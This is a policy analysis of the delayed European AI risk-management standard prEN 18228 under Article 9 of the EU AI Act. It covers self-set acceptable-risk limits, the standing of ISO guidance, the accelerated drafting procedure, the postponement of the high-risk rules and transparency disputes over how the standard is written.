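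To influence the draft, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) sent JTC 21 a consolidated set of comments after a committee ballot in June 2025. Ongoing standards projects are confidential, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot easily follow the argument over acceptability.

The argument against setting a single level of acceptable risk is that none could suit both a hiring tool and a surgical robot. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that developers will judge which risks are acceptable, but want those judgements to be more principled. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they draw on negligence law and medical-device regulation to suggest that developers could consider whether a control is worth its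 cost, whether it reduces the system's benefits and whether a risk is serious enough to justify spending limited resources on it.

Medical devices are the best evidence for this reply, because manufacturers have long set their own criteria under ISO 14971. But for most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body reviews the manufacturer's work before the device reaches the market. The draft gives AI providers the same freedom to set criteria, yet most providers of the systems listed in Annex III, including the seller of the ranking tool, will assess themselves.

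The reply is also an argument only against a universal limit. A standard for hiring tools could cap the difference between the wrongful rejection rates of men and women without affecting surgical robots. prEN 18228 leaves room for something like this, since its introduction says that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular AI systems. Somebody would still have to choose the cap, but it would apply to every seller of hiring tools, and a company could not raise it to let its own failing product pass.

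## Why ISO guidance gives no presumption of conformity, and why the European standard is late

No cited standard yet covers Article 9, so providers cannot get the presumption of conformity for their risk management. ISO/IEC 23894 has been available since 2023 and has a European edition, EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024. Following that edition does not give the presumption, though a provider who sees "EN" on the cover might reasonably think it does.

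A standard gains legal effect under the AI Act only when it is cited in the Official Journal, as the European Commission confirmed in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. This applies even to standards written at the Commission's own request. The "EN" in a standard's name means that CEN and CENELEC have adopted the text and that their members must make it a national standard. Those members come from 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, where the AI Act is not law. In October 2026 the European Parliament's research service counted one cited standard, which deals with quality management.

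### The finding on ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission has rejected at least one existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, as a way to cover Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

This finding concerned ISO/IEC 42001, so it does not formally settle anything about ISO/IEC 23894 and Article 9. But the point about risk readily applies to them, because ISO/IEC 23894 uses ISO 31000's definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the Act's own definition matters most in Article 9. The point about management systems applies less well, because ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on a process and does not set requirements for a management system.

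Under the ISO guidance, insurance against claims can count as risk treatment for the seller of the ranking tool. But it does not reduce the risk to applicants, which is the risk that matters under Article 9.

The presumption of conformity also covers only systems that conform to a standard's requirements, and ISO/IEC 23894 contains recommendations but no requirements. The Commission could hardly cite it unless it were rewritten.

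### The case for using ISO guidance anyway

Many companies already manage risk under ISO 31000. Adding a second process for the EU costs money, which small companies are least able to afford. The ISO guidance is also finished, while the European standard is still a draft. The Commission does not object in principle to international standards, since it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 to find out whether an existing standard would be enough.

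JTC 21 relied heavily on ISO's work. The sample of prEN 18228 from iTeh Standards includes definitions from Guide 51 and from ISO standards on quality management, software testing, and health and safety at work. The draft covers ISO 31000 in a one-page informative annex near the end. JTC 21 chose ISO's product-safety tradition over its organisational risk management tradition, which makes sense for a law about harm to people. Long experience of ISO 31000 will therefore help a company less than it might expect.

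Such a company can still use its ISO work as evidence, though without the presumption. The seller of the ranking tool could give an authority its list of risk sources, notes from meetings with applicants' groups and monitoring records. These would help show that it had identified risks and kept them under review. It would have to add Article 9's two judgements on residual risk, along with evidence on design and testing. It would also have to re-examine every risk it had decided to insure or retain, and ask who would suffer the harm.

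### How the standard fell behind

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The AI Act was still a proposal then, and the Commission later recalled that its request addressed the technical areas in that proposal. The final Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so for more than a year the drafters were working towards a text that could still change, including its sentence on residual risk, which was later changed.

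In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Problems like these take more than two months to fix. According to iTeh Standards, prEN 18228 was due to go to public enquiry that month. It went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months late.

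CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request to match the final Act and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. Given their condition, the drafts were unlikely to be ready after a four-month extension, half of which had already passed when the Commission granted it.

Dependencies between the standards still cause delay. The requirements of prEN 18228 include, by reference, some or all of the content of another draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider therefore cannot fully apply the risk management standard until prEN 18229-1 is finished too.

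### The accelerated procedure

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could also skip the formal vote that normally follows.

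Normally a committee revises its draft in response to enquiry comments before the formal vote. If the vote is skipped to save time under the accelerated procedure, JTC 21 will address the comments in the next version of the standard, which it will start preparing as soon as the first is published.

A trade union might use the enquiry to ask for a cap on the gap between men's and women's wrongful rejection rates. If the enquiry result is positive, the request has to wait for the second edition, while providers may already be using the first to claim the presumption of conformity. To get the cap into the first edition, the union would have to persuade enough national bodies to reject the whole draft, which would delay it further. This is a serious drawback of the faster process, because the standard's most disputed feature is that providers set their own limits.

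The members of the small drafting group were already active in JTC 21, so organisations that could not afford to take part earlier were unlikely to gain a seat. The Commission acknowledges that the groups it funds to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses find standards work long and costly. A faster process might ease that burden, but they would have less influence over the text.

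CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. It had good reason to hurry, since at the time the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. A late standard also causes problems, because each provider then has to work out for itself what Article 9 means.

### The enquiry, and a standard that got through

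The comment period on prEN 18228 varied by country. Denmark's ended in July 2026, but in Germany DIN published its bilingual edition only on 11 September and took comments until 11 November. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. That is three months after the end of CEN and CENELEC's target period and almost two years after the Commission's first deadline.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, is further along. CEN and CENELEC were about to send it to enquiry when they announced the accelerated procedure. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). By the end of that month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had announced it as the first published standard supporting the Act. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision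 (EU) 2026/2274. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

| Stage | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18228, risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Start of public enquiry | autumn 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Publication | July 2026 | planned for 30 March 2027 |
| Citation | October 2026 | none yet |

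EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If prEN 18228 comes out on 30 March 2027 and the Commission takes as long, citation would follow in early July 2027. That is probably optimistic, because the Commission may want to examine this standard more closely. Companies have run quality management systems for decades, but nobody has much experience of deciding when a residual risk to a fundamental right is acceptable.

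### The postponement

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were late. The Council of the European Union (2026) dates Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and its own decision to 29 June, so the adoption date of 29 May given by the European Parliament's research service must be a mistake. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Act's general date of application.

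The high-risk rules now apply from two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the ranking tool;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU product law already regulates.

On the optimistic timetable, the seller of the ranking tool would have a little over eight months between the standard's publication and the first of these dates, and five months between its citation and that date. The seller could use the published text before citation, but the Commission might later refuse to cite it or exclude part of it. If citation were delayed by more than five further months, the seller would have to show compliance with Article 9 without the presumption of conformity.

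The Commission can fill such a gap with common specifications. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it was not planning any at that stage but might issue guidance. It would reconsider if it found that the finished standards did not satisfy the Act's requirements. That condition does not cover a standard that satisfies the requirements but arrives late.

### Would the draft pass the Commission's checklist?

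To decide whether to cite a standard, the Commission will use a checklist that it agreed with CEN-CENELEC for outside consultants. For the AI standards, its own staff will do the assessment. Under the checklist, a standard should:

- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- contain reproducible tests, so that compliance is objectively verifiable;
- avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably;
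- set requirements for the product, rather than for the company's competence or resources.

The first two criteria seem hard for prEN 18228 to meet, because it lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. An assessor could verify that the seller of the ranking tool had set an overall limit before testing, had evidence for it and had applied it correctly. That check is reproducible, but it does not show whether the seller chose the right limit.

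The third criterion weighs against setting a numerical limit, because "acceptable" is a word in the law and a committee that gave it a number would arguably be interpreting the law. The drafters can avoid this by letting the provider set the level, but that gives the provider more room for arbitrary choices. They could reduce that room by saying more precisely what evidence a provider must have for its limit and when that evidence is too weak. The draft's annex on such evidence is only informative, so it cannot impose requirements.

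Applied literally, the fourth criterion would also be a problem for prEN 18228, which has clauses on management responsibilities and the competence of personnel. It would have been a bigger problem for EN 18286, which is entirely about how an organisation runs its work, but the Commission cited that standard anyway, so the checklist evidently allows some judgement.

EN 18286 is only a partial precedent, however. Article 17 requires a quality management system, so a standard that describes a good one supplies what the law requires. Article 9 requires a risk management system, but it also requires that the residual risk be acceptable. A closer comparison is ISO 14971, whose European edition the Commission has cited under the EU's medical device rules even though it too leaves acceptable risk levels to the manufacturer. The lack of risk levels in prEN 18228 therefore probably won't prevent citation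 by itself. Vague rules on how providers must choose and justify their levels are a more likely reason for refusal or restriction, especially since the February 2025 review had already criticized the drafts' level of detail.

Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An opponent of self-set limits who lost the argument in JTC 21 could try to persuade a government to object.

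### Who can see how the standard was written?

A complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, led to the Commission's reply. The group argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, open up the minutes and working documents, and introduce rules on balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

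The Commission cited a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is relevant, but a headcount does not show who writes the text or has time to attend every meeting. The Commission also rejected the expert groups' rules on conflicts of interest because they would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a fair reason not to exclude providers, but it does not justify keeping their affiliations secret.

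The Commission said that it did not receive the committee's agendas and minutes directly and had no record of the experts' affiliations. The online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Yet five officials from the Commission's AI Office have access to the JTC 21 folders on that platform, so the Commission knows more about the committee's work than the public does.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, acknowledged that the Commission had clarified its role. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. She noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on agendas, minutes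 or lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission for more transparency from the organisations that develop the standards.

The Commission accepts that it would have to disclose the text of prEN 18228 once it had cited the standard, because the standard would then form part of EU law. Until then, readers have to get the draft through the standards bodies, and DIN charges from €173.40 for its edition. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents, including minutes, to the bodies that take part in the work. An applicant whom the ranking tool rejects could therefore one day read the standard that let the seller choose its own limit, but not the discussion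 in which the committee decided to allow this.
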